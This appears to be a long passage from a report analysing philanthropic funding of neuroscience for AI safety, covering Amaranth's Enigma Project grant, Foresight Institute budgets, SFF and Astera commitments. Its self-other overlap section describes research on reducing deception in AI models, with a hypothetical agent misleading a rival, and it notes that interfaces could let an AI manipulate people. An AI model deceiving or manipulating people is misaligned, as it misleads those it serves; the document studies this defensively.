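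The split between companies and research seems to have stayed fairly steady. Fickel spent the first $100 million in about 18 months, 70% of it on start-ups and the rest on ambitious academic projects. Grants make up just under 30% of the larger total that the foundation reports for grants and investments combined.

The totals for Fickel's Amaranth Foundation come from its website and from press coverage, and they don't show yearly payments. Tax returns would normally show how much the foundation paid and when, but they are easy to confuse with those of a different Amaranth Foundation in Philadelphia. Granted AI, a grant-search website, lists the Philadelphia foundation as having received its tax ruling in 1994, with $45,000 in assets and a median grant of $500.

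The foundation's activity is also hard to separate from Fickel's private investing. Amaranth and Starbloom share a chief operating officer. Colville's biography on the foundation's website describes his former job there as building up the longevity focus of "the family office", a firm that manages one wealthy family's money. A press report that "Amaranth invested" in something may therefore refer to a gift, or to a purchase of shares by either the foundation or Fickel's other entities.

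### The reasons behind the neuroscience grants

The foundation invites applications for "rigorously reasoned, moonshot projects" and doesn't ask applicants to show a benefit for AI safety. Its grants for research on ageing, which clearly don't belong in any total of AI safety funding, include fast awards of up to $500,000, a fellowship for young scientists and a prize for work already finished.

Four neuroscience recipients are more difficult to classify: the Enigma Project, E11 Bio, Forest Neurotech and Neuropixels.

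Amaranth's funding of the Enigma Project at Stanford University has the clearest safety rationale. Vance reports that Fickel is interested partly because the project might produce a digital representation of the brain that could help train AI systems, which he hopes will make the combination of humans and machines safer. Because this is only part of his interest, the funding is mixed-purpose. Calling it safety-first would require evidence that Amaranth chose Enigma over other projects for its safety value, and the foundation's general invitation suggests otherwise.

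E11 Bio, a focused research organization that develops brain-mapping technology, is a borderline case. In news reproduced by Granted AI, the foundation gives faster, cheaper and more accessible mapping as the attraction. The 2024 roadmap makes a safety case for such maps, but Amaranth was already funding E11 Bio when the roadmap came out. The support is general on a strict reading, or mixed-purpose if one takes the roadmap as a statement of what the foundation already believed.

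Forest Neurotech's stated purpose is medical. It makes implants that emit ultrasound pulses, which researchers can use to study the causes of mental illness and neurological disease. Convergent Research announced $18 million for Forest from Fickel, Eric Schmidt (the former Google chief executive), Griffin Catalyst and the Riley & Susan Bechtel Foundation, but did not give each donor's share. Crediting all of it to Fickel would overstate his gift, and judged by Forest's stated purpose, none of it counts as AI safety funding.

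Neuropixels are thin silicon probes that record the firing of hundreds of neurons at once. The roadmap recommends better electrodes, but that doesn't show why Amaranth supported Neuropixels. Without a published reason or amount, this support counts as general neuroscience funding by default. Imec, the Belgian research centre that manufactures the probes, is also a partner in Enigma, so listing Neuropixels and Enigma as separate gifts could count some money twice.

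Several of the foundation's advisers lead organisations that it or Fickel has funded. Adam Marblestone runs Convergent Research, which launched E11 Bio and Forest. Martin Borch Jensen helps lead the fast grants for ageing research. Colville and Laura Deming co-founded age1, a longevity investment fund whose largest backer is Fickel. Such overlaps are unsurprising in a small field, and advisers who build things may well pick better projects. But the overlaps suggest that knowing the people involved matters a good deal in choosing projects, and an outsider can't check how much weight safety received.

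Forest is also an example of how little control donors have over what their gifts eventually lead to. Members of Forest's team helped found Merge Labs, which launched with 14 times the sum announced for Forest. Merge's commercial investors have no obligation to pursue the goals of Forest's donors.

### What the Enigma Project records and predicts

Amaranth gave Enigma $30 million, equal to roughly 30% of all the grants it reports. Vance doesn't say over how many years. Andreas Tolias, Tirin Moore and Sophia Sanborn lead the project with Barun Dutta of imec.

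The Bloomberg profile describes Enigma as an attempt to model how each neuron operates throughout the brain. Stanford's *Marlowe Computing Spotlight*, an interview with Tolias's laboratory, describes the aim as a model of the mouse and primate brain, trained on the responses of millions of neurons to natural scenes. Enigma's main published results so far cover only the mouse visual cortex.

Enigma's researchers record neural activity with calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow. They fit a small window over a mouse's visual cortex and hold its head still while it runs on a wheel and watches films, photographs and simple moving patterns. A laser microscope measures the glow of thousands of neurons several times a second. Other instruments track the mouse's pupils and running speed, because the same image can produce a different response when the animal is more alert.

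Much of the groundwork predates Fickel's gift. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* traces MICrONS, a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, to the mid-2010s, when a US intelligence research agency asked whether AI could improve by learning how the brain learns. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) built a digital twin and applied it to MICrONS. This is the eight-mouse study behind the roadmap's estimate that pooled data can reduce the recording needed from each new animal.

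Their model adds two parts to the usual shared core and individual readouts. One computes what the mouse saw, given the position of its eye. The other estimates the animal's state from its running and pupil size. For a new mouse, researchers leave the core unchanged and fit only the other parts.

Wang and colleagues scored the model by dividing the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by an estimate of the best correlation a perfect model could reach on such noisy data. If a perfect model could reach a correlation of 0.6 and the twin reached 0.39, the twin's score would be 0.65. With less than 30 minutes of recording, the twin's median score exceeded 0.65 in every new mouse.

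The researchers trained the model only on natural videos, then tested its predictions of neurons' responses to unfamiliar kinds of images (flashing dots, moving dots and drifting striped patches). Given 16 minutes of video data from a new mouse, it scored above 0.55 on the striped patches. Among the 11% of neurons most sensitive to the angle of a pattern, its estimate of a neuron's preferred angle was typically within about 4 degrees of the measured angle. The model's description of each neuron's behaviour also helped identify the neuron's anatomical type, with 32% accuracy across 11 types, compared with 9% by chance.

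This partly addresses the worry that digital twins work only on familiar images. The worry remains for adversarial examples, because striped patches are unfamiliar but nobody designed them to fool the model.

### More neurons, smaller gains

*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger dataset, with more than 150 billion samples of activity from 2.3 million neurons in 73 mice. Each of the 323 recording sessions captured about 7,000 neurons on average, and the model was trained on all of the sessions together.

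OmniMouse is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers trained it on segments of neural activity, video and behaviour about two seconds long, hiding part of each segment for the network to reconstruct. They hid data in 119 different patterns, so the same model can forecast neural activity from the preceding second, predict some neurons' activity from that of others, or infer the animal's behaviour from its brain activity.

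The table gives the correlation between OmniMouse's predictions and single recordings, where 1 would be perfect. "Small" means 5 million adjustable parameters and "large" means 80 million. Willeke and colleagues did not correct for noise, so the scores look lower than the earlier twin's and aren't directly comparable to them.

| What the model predicts | Best specialised rival, 8 mice | Small OmniMouse, same data | Small OmniMouse, all data | Large OmniMouse, all data |
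|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural activity from the previous second | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| The same, with the video | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Neural activity from 256 other neurons | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| The same, with the video | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Eye position | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Running speed | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The model outperforms competing models on everything except running speed with little data. But a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activity. Some of the rest is noise that no model could predict, and these scores don't show how much.

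Going from eight mice to the full dataset, about 40 times as many sessions, raised the small model's four scores for neural activity by 0.03 to 0.08. Willeke and colleagues call such gains modest. They hope that larger and more varied recordings will produce sudden new abilities, as they believe happened with language models, but this is an analogy and their curves don't yet show it.

Enlarging the OmniMouse network stopped improving its predictions at around 80 million parameters, and a 300-million-parameter version did hardly any better. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes models of about a billion parameters, trained on 64 advanced graphics chips. Based on the OmniMouse results, a donor who wants better predictions should fund recordings before chips.

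Fickel was not the only funder. Willeke and colleagues thank the James Fickel Enigma Project Fund first, then list the US National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, the intelligence research agency that funded MICrONS, the European Research Council and several German funders. A US government laboratory supplied computing power. The researchers don't say how much each funder contributed, so outsiders can't tell what the $30 million paid for on its own.

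### Metamorphic and the missing safety result

About two years after the press reported the gift, Enigma has produced strong neuroscience but has not demonstrated a safety result. Neither mouse paper tests whether its model makes another AI system harder to fool, easier to control or more faithful to what people intend. The obvious experiment would be to train one image classifier with help from the twin and another with ordinary adversarial training, then compare them. Adversarial training did better in the roadmap's simulation of that comparison.

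A larger problem is that Fickel wants to understand how human values arise in the brain, but recordings of a mouse watching films provide little information about values of any kind. If Steven Byrnes is right that human motives originate in the hypothalamus and brainstem, Enigma has been recording from the wrong part of the brain for that purpose. Its results are more relevant to robust perception.

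The researchers describe other aims. The laboratory told Stanford that the model should serve as a tool for neuroscience and a source of designs for more efficient computer vision. According to the Simons Foundation's *Andreas Tolias, Ph.D*, Tolias also wants to design AI that is smarter, more efficient and "inherently interpretable". Interpretability would help with safety, but Willeke and colleagues list the difficulty of interpreting large transformers among OmniMouse's limitations.

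Some people who worked on Enigma have since moved into business. Metamorphic, an AI company, says its founding team's earlier work includes Enigma, Neuropixels and MICrONS. It is building large models trained on neural data and expects the next advances in intelligence to come from a change in form, not just from making systems bigger. Its recruitment notice mentions efficiency, flexibility and robustness but not safety.

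A company can raise more money than a university project, and if brain-trained models prove more robust, a commercial product would spread that benefit. But an approach that makes AI more capable without making it more controllable could add to the danger that worried Fickel. Metamorphic's stated goals point more to this risk than to the benefit, though a job notice is weak evidence of what a company will do.

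### Planning for automated research

In 2025 Amaranth asked neuroscientists what would help if AI systems were doing most AI research by late 2027. It did this through a request for information, which is a way to collect ideas and not in itself an offer of funding.

Much of the foundation's roadmap could not be finished by that date, because its large projects would take up to seven years. At the growth rates the roadmap reports, the number of neurons that researchers can record at once would rise in two years by a factor of about 2.4 with imaging and 1.3 with electrodes. New recording tools would barely have come into use. The scenario favours work that can use existing data, such as applying neuroscience methods to the internal workings of AI models.

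It could also favour collecting data quickly and leaving the analysis to AI. Granted AI's copy of the project list on the foundation's website includes no grant made in response to the request, but Amaranth's next published plan takes a similar approach. In *Building AI Neuroscience*, posted on the foundation's blog in June, Mineault (2026) proposes AI agents that read papers, form hypotheses, write analysis software and design experiments on the brain.

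An AI agent can test code in seconds, but a study of living animals may take years. Mineault therefore wants funders to move as much of the work as possible onto computers. Agents would search atlases, which are datasets broad enough to be useful for questions their makers never thought of, and test ideas on digital twins. Scientists would then check the promising ideas in real subjects. An agent has already matched the best existing methods for predicting neural activity, but Mineault expects neuroscience to need specialised data and software that no single laboratory could build.

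This would give Enigma's models a new use, since a twin allows almost unlimited simulated experiments. It would also make their errors more important, because if a twin is wrong about a neuron, the agent's conclusions will be wrong too until somebody checks them in a real mouse.

The post opens by citing treatments for brain disease and the understanding of intelligence as reasons to speed up neuroscience. Faster neuroscience would help with AI safety only if it began to catch up with AI. The same kind of agent can also speed up AI research, where most experiments already run on computers, so neuroscience could advance several times faster than it does today and still fall further behind.

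## Grants from AI safety funders

Fickel came to AI safety through ageing and brain research. Donors who started with AI safety have mostly funded fields other than neuroscience. The Foresight Institute is the clearest exception, because its AI safety grants have covered neurotechnology since they began in 2023. But these grants are small, and their budget also covers several other subjects.

### Foresight's budget from 2023 to 2026

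Foresight was founded in 1986 out of enthusiasm for nanotechnology, which it still funds along with longevity research. In August 2023 it opened an AI safety programme with $1 million to $1.2 million a year for grants. The programme funded neurotechnology, computer security, and research on how large numbers of people and AI systems can interact safely.

By late 2024 the budget had grown to between $1.5 million and $2 million, according to Foresight Institute's *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants*, and Foresight had added a fourth area, using AI to automate research and forecasting. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) gives a range of $4.5 million to $5.5 million for the same four areas. The only figure for 2026 is second-hand, from fundsforNGOs, a website that lists funding opportunities. It reports about $3 million a year across seven areas, including longevity and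 nanotechnology.

Foresight's announcements don't divide the budget by area. The last column of the table shows what neurotechnology would have received if the budget had been split equally among areas, and is not an estimate of what Foresight gave it.

| | Announced yearly budget | Areas sharing it | Neurotechnology's part if split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1–1.2 million | 3 | $330,000–400,000 |
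| Late 2024 | $1.5–2 million | 4 | $375,000–500,000 |
| 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million | 4 | $1.1–1.4 million |
| 2026 | about $3 million | 7 | about $430,000 |

Foresight Institute's *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026) record $1.52 million spent on the AI safety programme in 2024, at the bottom of the announced budget range. Accrual accounts like these can include expenses not yet paid, but Foresight owed only about $32,000 in total at the end of the year, so it had already paid out nearly all of the $1.52 million.

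The 2025 budget is a less reliable guide. The Foresight Institute entered that year with $1.42 million reserved for AI safety, less than a third of what it planned to give away, so it needed new donations or had to draw on its general funds. In mid-2025 it said in its newsletter that it was giving out $5 million a year and would replace general applications with requests for specific work in 39 areas. A notice on its neurotechnology call then said that the programme was changing focus and that Foresight would fund "only a small number of exceptional projects" in the third-quarter round. Neurotechnology may well have received less than an equal share that year.

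### The move to AI Nodes

For 2026, the Foresight Institute rebuilt the programme around two physical hubs. Its *AI for safety and science nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* offers grants, office space and computing power. One of the seven areas is brain-computer interfaces and whole brain emulation, which Foresight says it includes because they might improve "humanity's defensive position as AI advances".

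A later round of Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* grants closed on 31 October 2026. Grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000, and review takes about three months, so applicants should hear early in 2027. Foresight strongly prefers people who will work in person at a hub and who use AI as their main tool. Both preferences favour someone who analyses existing recordings on a laptop over a laboratory with microscopes and live mice.

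The safety rationale has also weakened. Foresight Institute's *III. AI-first science* lists whole brain emulation alongside nanotechnology and organ replacement. Foresight's reasons for funding it now include medicine, digital longevity, cognitive enhancement, space exploration and questions about sentience, followed by AI safety, which has "added urgency". Foresight argues that an emulated brain would be a human-like general intelligence that is easier to interpret and align than an artificial one, and that could cooperate or compete with it.

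Foresight still judges applications partly by how much they would reduce existential risk from AI. But it applies the same criterion to proposals for organ banking, which suggests reviewers don't apply it very strictly. Grants from this round are therefore best classed as mixed-purpose, although the earlier neurotechnology call was safety-first. Some of the work it invites, such as cheaper methods of brain preservation, clearly appeals to people interested in longevity, whether or not it helps with AI safety.

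### Where Foresight gets its money

The largest donors are anonymous. In an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors and grant-makers fund projects, the Foresight Institute said the programme relied on one recurring donation of about $1 million a year from an unnamed donor. The institute's accounts also show $4.49 million in cryptocurrency received in 2024 from unnamed donors, who restricted it to AI safety and an endowment.

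At the end of 2024, Foresight held $2.03 million in a fund labelled "WBE Endowment" (for whole brain emulation), more than it spent that year on all areas of AI safety combined. Researchers receive none of this money until Foresight spends it, so counting both the endowment and the grants it eventually pays for as neuroscience funding would count the same money twice.

The named donors have mostly given for other purposes or without specifying one. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, makes many of his AI safety donations through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recruits outside evaluators to recommend grants. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $175,000 from Tallinn for Foresight. In its 2026 round, the fund recommended that Foresight receive $769,000 from Tallinn, plus a matching pledge of $293,000, and $51,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of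 Facebook. If Foresight raises enough elsewhere to claim the whole pledge, the 2026 total will be $1.11 million.

All of this is for general support, so Foresight may spend it on other fields, such as nanotechnology. It therefore counts as mixed-purpose money under the rule for unrestricted gifts, and whatever Foresight passes on to researchers should be counted only once, as a Foresight grant. By contrast, Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) records a $485,000 grant specifically to expand Existential Hope, a programme that develops positive visions of the future. That grant should be left out of a neuroscience total.

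### What the neurotechnology call asks for

The Foresight Institute's call for neurotechnology proposals has two largely unrelated aims. One is to make AI systems safer by copying something from brains. The other is to make people more capable so that they, in the institute's words, "remain relevant alongside increasingly powerful AI".

The work on AI systems falls into three categories. The first is lo-fi emulation, which the Foresight Institute has pushed hardest. Its example in the original 2023 programme was to film a laboratory mouse for its whole life and train a model on the video, with no brain data. Foresight now also asks for cheaper ways to collect data and for models that predict how an animal will behave in situations unlike those in the training data. The second category is AI models adjusted to match human brain scans, or recordings of electrical activity at the scalp, in the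 hope of making the models more robust and considerate. The third includes add-on modules that imitate specialised brain functions such as empathy, and the use of neuroscientists' methods to interpret AI models.

For human capability, Foresight wants brain-computer interfaces that let people supervise AI more closely, such as a system that changes an AI's behaviour in response to signals from its user's brain. By the 2024 roadmap's figures, even the best current implanted electrodes transmit information only slightly faster than ordinary behaviour, so a supervisor with an implant would not communicate much faster than one with a keyboard. AE Studio, a software consultancy that has worked on such interfaces for years, warns that they could help an AI system manipulate people by giving it information about human thinking.

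The Foresight Institute accepts the objection that neuroscience may be too slow, so its 2025 rules gave priority to projects with concrete results within one to three years. At least three technical advisers assessed each proposal that passed an initial review, and applicants had a 15-minute interview. Foresight also refused to fund general alignment research, saying that many other funders already did. It therefore included neurotechnology partly because others had neglected the subject, and didn't need to believe that neuroscience was the best route to safe AI.

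### The funded projects

The Foresight Institute has published descriptions of about a dozen neurotechnology projects as examples of its past grants, but not the amounts. It names some recipients, including Catalin Mitelut of Netholabs, Isaak Freeman of the Boyden Lab, PK Douglas of Neurotrust AI and Uwe Kortshagen of the University of Minnesota, but lists them separately from the projects. The table combines the descriptions from two versions of Foresight's call.

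| Project | What the grant was for | Main product |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron input-output functions | Seed money for a plan to control and measure every neuron in a worm | Brain data |
| Expansion X-ray microtomography | A faster way to image brain wiring in fine detail | Imaging method |
| Connectomics protocol | A standard procedure for mapping whole brains with light | Imaging method |
| Silicon nanoparticles | Particles that let microscopes see deeper into living brains | Imaging method |
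| Lo-fi uploading | A "Turing test" for copies of animals, based on precise models of behaviour | Behavioural model and test |
| Simulated development | A simulation that grows a mature brain from a single cell | Computer model |
| Canonical microcircuits | AI built from circuit patterns found in the brain | AI model |
| Hierarchical neural ODE models | Networks that combine such circuits with differential equations | AI model |
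| Self-other overlap | A way to make AI systems less deceptive | AI training method |
| Brain-computer interfaces | A study of whether they could help people oversee AI within five years | Review and roadmap |
| Human-scale brain emulation | A survey of the field | Report |
| Neurotechnology map | A debate-mapping platform adapted to chart the field's claims and people | Online tool |

The two microcircuit projects are similar enough that they may be one grant described twice. About a third of the listed projects would measure brains or improve the tools for doing so. The rest are software, reports and AI research, which is roughly what one would expect from grants of this size. In the programme's first months, the Foresight Institute made 10 grants totalling $440,000 across all three areas, an average of $44,000, while Amaranth's gift to Enigma was nearly 700 times that average.

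The worm project shows how much work is needed before a small grant could lead to safer AI. *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, and biologists have had its connectome, or wiring diagram, for decades. The wiring alone doesn't reveal how each neuron responds to signals, which is described by its input-output function. The researchers plan to work out these functions by controlling neurons one at a time and measuring the effects. One group would speed up electrical recording, another would collect molecular data, and a third would combine both in computer models.

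This is sensible neuroscience, but the case for its contribution to AI safety is much weaker. According to the grant description, the results would inform whole brain emulation, which would make biological intelligence faster, better connected and safer. For this to matter, methods that work on 302 neurons must extend to 86 billion, someone must build the emulation, and both must happen before advanced AI arrives by another route. Foresight paid only for the start of a much larger project, so even the first of these steps depends on other donors.

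Expansion X-ray microtomography is meant to reduce the cost of getting a human connectome. Researchers embed brain tissue in a gel that swells, which makes very small structures big enough to image. They then take X-ray pictures from many angles and combine them into a three-dimensional map, much as a hospital CT scanner does. The applicant expects this to remove the delay caused by slow imaging. The safety argument here is more specific, namely that maps of human brains might show how empathy, sociability and motivation work, which AI designers could then use.

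The description of the nanoparticle project doesn't mention AI. Light scatters as it passes through living tissue, which limits how deep a microscope can image. The researchers want to reduce the scattering with silicon particles that the body tolerates, which they say would improve understanding of how mammalian brains compute. The grant still counts as safety-first because Foresight chose the project through a safety programme.

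In 2023 Foresight seems to have had more proposals it wanted to fund than money to fund them. In its appeal it reported that it had often given successful applicants only the minimum they asked for, and that those 10 projects could have made good use of $2.4 million. It had also turned away 12 other applications that it considered worth funding, which sought a total of between $890,000 and $3.1 million. These figures also cover computer security and multi-agent research, and they come from an organisation asking for money.

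### Self-other overlap

The project on Foresight's list most directly connected to today's AI systems concerns self-other overlap. In neuroscience, the term refers to evidence that the brain uses some of the same activity for a person's own experiences, such as pain, and for those of someone else. Many researchers think this is related to empathy. In AI, Foresight uses the term for a model whose internal activity is much the same when it processes a situation about itself as when it processes one about someone else. The project's researchers wanted to find out whether increasing this similarity would make a model less likely to deceive.

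AE Studio has been one of the idea's main promoters. It wants to reverse-engineer several mechanisms behind human prosociality (the tendency to help and cooperate) for AI. These include self-other overlap, theory of mind (the ability to work out what somebody else believes), and attention schema theory (an account of how the brain models its own attention).

Suppose an AI agent knows that a prize is in the left-hand box and wants a rival to open the right-hand one. To mislead the rival, the agent has to keep its own belief separate from the one it wants the rival to hold. This should be harder if training has made its representations of itself and of others overlap closely. One way to train for overlap is to give a model pairs of matching situations, one about itself and one about another person, and adjust its weights to reduce the difference in its internal activity between the two.

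The method is attractive partly because nobody has to decide which answers are honest. Ordinary training from human feedback rewards responses that people approve of, and a model can learn to behave well only in the situations its trainers thought to check. The researchers hoped that overlap would work alongside such training and carry over to new situations. They planned to test it on language models and on agents that learn by trial and error, and to see whether it was general enough to work in larger systems.

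An AI system needs to distinguish itself from other people for legitimate purposes. A tutor, for example, has to know that the student doesn't yet understand what the tutor does. A model that lost the distinction completely might become honest but useless. AE Studio's own list contains this tension, because it includes theory of mind, which depends on separating one's own beliefs from another person's. A convincing experiment would therefore have to show less deception with no loss of ordinary ability or of skill at judging what others know. It would also have to test kinds of deception that don't resemble the training examples, since a model might learn only to give the right answer about boxes.

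Foresight's entry describes what the researchers hoped to show, and AE Studio's post gives the reasons for trying. Neither reports results, so neither is evidence about how well the method works.

Whether this project counts as neuroscience depends on the definition. It borrows a hypothesis from neuroscience, which is enough to make it NeuroAI. But it needs no electrodes, scanners or animals and would produce no new knowledge about the brain, so a donor who wanted to pay for brain research would be surprised to be funding it. Including projects like this one makes the field look larger and more relevant to current AI, while leaving them out gives a better idea of how much safety money reaches laboratories that study brains.

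### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn's giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund is far larger than Foresight's budget. The Fund recommended $34.33 million of grants in its 2025 round, with about 0.5% going to Foresight. None of the grants' stated purposes mentions neuroscience.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's selection process makes this a little more informative than it looks. Each evaluator estimates how much good additional money would do for each applicant, Tallinn decides how much to trust each evaluator, and software converts those judgements into grant amounts. The Fund designed the process to favour applications that at least one evaluator is excited about, whatever the others think. If even one of the twelve evaluators had been enthusiastic about brain research, some neuroscience could probably have been funded, provided somebody had applied.

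Even the Foresight grant seems to have had little to do with neuroscience. Evaluators in the "Freedom" track, which supports uses of AI that prevent concentrations of power, recommended $142,000 of the $175,000. Foresight's work on decentralised systems serves that cause. However, the evaluators often ignored the boundaries between tracks, so this is only weak evidence of their motives.

The 2026 list is longer, with more than 110 grants, and again no stated purpose mentions neuroscience. Most grants are listed as "general support", so a neuroscience project within a broader organisation would not show up. Searching by recipient can also be misleading. About $5.75 million goes to Convergent Research, the non-profit that launched E11 Bio and Forest Neurotech, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund assigned all of it to two other ventures, Atlas Computing and Oath Technologies.

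The list for a 2023 Survival and Flourishing Fund round includes $269,200 for "Hebbar Cognition Theory", $87,000 for "Dupuis Cyborg Cognition" and $13,800 for "Greene Lab Cognitive Oversight". These grants came through a related programme called Lightspeed Grants, and the list marks their purposes as still to be announced. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists also study cognition, so the titles alone are not enough to count any of these grants as neuroscience funding.

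The Survival and Flourishing Fund may soon become more important to this field. In 2026 it added a separate round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", with an expected $2 million to $4 million from Tallinn. The Fund argues that enhancing human intelligence would give people another way to keep pace with AI, which might otherwise replace them. This is close to Foresight's argument for brain-computer interfaces, and the expected sum is at least as much as Foresight could plausibly have spent on neurotechnology in a year. However, the round could also cover genetics, drugs and philosophy, so the share for neuroscience will be clear only from the individual grants, which the Fund planned to announce by the end of November 2026.

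### Coefficient Giving and the smaller funds

The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as by far the largest funder of AI safety. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of its money. It has also funded neuroscience. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended an unrestricted gift of $2.97 million to a group with an unusual approach to mapping the brain, enough to support up to nine postdoctoral researchers and their materials and equipment.

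That gift is nearly twice what Foresight spent on AI safety in all of 2024, and it paid for the sort of work that Foresight now defends on safety grounds. Open Philanthropy cared a great deal about AI, and one of the two scientific advisers who helped its staff assess the proposal was Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. But Open Philanthropy justified the gift by its value to medicine, so it counts as general neuroscience funding. The staff hoped that better neuroscience would reduce the burden of neurodegenerative and mental disorders, and they acknowledged that they hadn't looked deeply into the possible benefits.

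The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants, often to individuals. EA Funds, which ran it, announced in 2026 that it was closing the fund after more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million since 2017. The average grant was about $43,000, almost the same as Foresight's early average. These totals don't show whether any of the money went to neuroscience, but a fund that supported so many speculative projects could easily have backed a few in the field.

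Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, starts with about $1 million. EA Funds lists technical safety and governance as the main subjects, supported by forecasting and efforts to bring people into the field. The fund is also open to work on whether digital minds could be sentient. It neither lists nor excludes neuroscience, and it invites ideas that funders wouldn't have thought to request. A neuroscientist with a clear safety argument could apply, most likely for less than $150,000.

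Manifund gives some experienced people a budget to grant as they see fit. Among the largest 2025 grants it lists for several of these grant-makers, the closest to neuroscience is for a pilot experiment on reducing the need for sleep with orexin, a brain chemical that keeps people awake. Two grant-makers supported it, one with $50 and the other $100.

### The Alignment Project's first awards

The Alignment Project is the largest public test of what alignment researchers want to work on. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60 of them.

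The Institute's examples of the fields involved are mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Cognitive science is the closest of these to neuroscience, but much of it consists of behavioural experiments that involve no brain data. None of the three projects the Institute chose to describe in detail is about brains. One builds an AI system designed to judge evidence without pursuing goals of its own, another applies economists' theories of incentives to AI, and the third tries to make the training of AI models more predictable.

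A philanthropic total can't include the full £27 million, because the backers include government bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia and four companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services). The philanthropic partners include Schmidt Sciences and Renaissance Philanthropy. OpenAI's £5.6 million is the only contribution with a published amount. The other £21.4 million mixes public, commercial and charitable money, which the announcement doesn't break down. If any of the 60 awards turns out to be for neuroscience, it shouldn't be counted as a philanthropic grant unless its funding source is known.

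### Why safety funders buy so little neuroscience

Neither the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 announcement nor EA Funds' plan for its new fund gives a reason for leaving out neuroscience. Funders seldom explain why they don't fund something, and most of the available explanations come from people who want them to spend more on neuroscience.

AE Studio claims that knowledge of human brains contains useful hints for alignment. It suspects that AI safety researchers confuse this modest claim with three bolder ones, all of which it rejects: that advanced AI will work like a brain, that neuroscientists already understand kindness, and that AI should copy human social behaviour wholesale. It adds that the AI safety field recruits heavily from mathematics and computer science, so many of its researchers know little about recent work on the brain.

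This is a guess by a company with a background in neuroscience, but there is some support for the part about expertise. EA Funds mentioned limited in-house knowledge, as well as a lack of good opportunities, when it explained why its new fund would support biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI. A small team that can't judge a virology proposal would presumably have trouble with one about calcium imaging. Funders can also disagree with the premise of the research. The senior funder whom Steven Byrnes tried to persuade thought that people get their sense of justice from reason, in which case studying the hypothalamus would be a waste of money.

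Cost may matter more than any of this. Open Philanthropy's brain-mapping gift came to about $330,000 for each researcher it could support, including materials and equipment. A typical grant from the Transformative AI Fund would pay for less than half of one such position, and the largest typical grant in Foresight's current round, $100,000, for less than a third. That $100,000 could fund someone who needs only a computer to work on AI models for most of a year. Funders who make many small grants will therefore tend to support simulations, surveys and software, even if they are keen on neuroscience. Funders who can afford laboratory work have so far paid for it for reasons other than AI safety.

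## The Astera Institute's brain-inspired AI programme

Jed McCaleb, who founded the cryptocurrency projects Ripple and Stellar, set up the Astera Institute as a private foundation in 2020 with his spouse, the biologist Seemay Chou. It can afford almost any laboratory work it wants. Amaranth and Foresight mostly pay other people to do research, whereas Astera hires neuroscientists and AI engineers and runs much of the work itself. It has also promised far more money than either, so how one classifies Astera affects the wide total more than any other decision.

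### Two commitments and the spending so far

In December, Astera (2025) promised more than $600 million over ten years for a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, known for working out how the primate brain represents faces. The following February, McCaleb (2026) promised over $1 billion, also over ten years, in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*. George came from Google DeepMind and had earlier co-founded two AI companies, Numenta and Vicarious.

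The $1 billion and the $600 million for neuroscience are best read as separate commitments that add up to at least $1.6 billion. According to Forbes' *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint For AI* (2026), which is partly based on an interview with McCaleb, the neuroscience money comes "on top of" the $1 billion. McCaleb's own wording is ambiguous. He wrote that Astera would "continue to support this effort", and he described neuroscience and AI as two closely integrated programmes. If "this effort" means both, the $1 billion could include the $600 million, which would leave only about $400 million for AI.

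Astera already has enough money for both. ProPublica's *Astera Institute*, a summary of the foundation's tax returns, shows $2.62 billion in assets at the end of 2024. Most of this came from $1.8 billion in contributions between 2020 and 2022, presumably from McCaleb. Forbes describes the $1 billion as part of his personal fortune, but some or all of it may have been in the foundation for years. A total of philanthropic funding should therefore count what Astera spends, not what McCaleb gives to it.

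It is unknown how much of the $1.6 billion Astera has spent, because the latest return that ProPublica lists is for 2024, before either announcement. Astera's expenses rose from $27.5 million in 2023 to $106 million in 2024, mainly because of grants to donor-advised funds rather than a rapid expansion of research. Grantable's *Astera Institute*, which draws on the same return, lists four grants totalling $83.3 million, and Granted AI reports that $81.7 million of this went to two donor-advised funds. Astera's charitable payments in 2024 were $96.3 million, which left only about $13 million for everything other than grants, including salaries, the residency programme and administration. The summary doesn't show how much of that paid for AI or neuroscience.

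George told Forbes that he hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of 2026. If each earned $450,000, about what Astera paid its best-paid engineer in 2024, their salaries would cost $13.5 million a year. To spend $1 billion in a decade, Astera would need a much larger staff, a great deal of computing power, or other uses for the money, such as buying shares. Astera's *Foundation* describes grants and investments as a continuum and explains that the institute structures some programme spending as investments. Neither announcement rules out such investments, so the $1.6 billion may not all be gifts.

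### From brain recordings to AI designs

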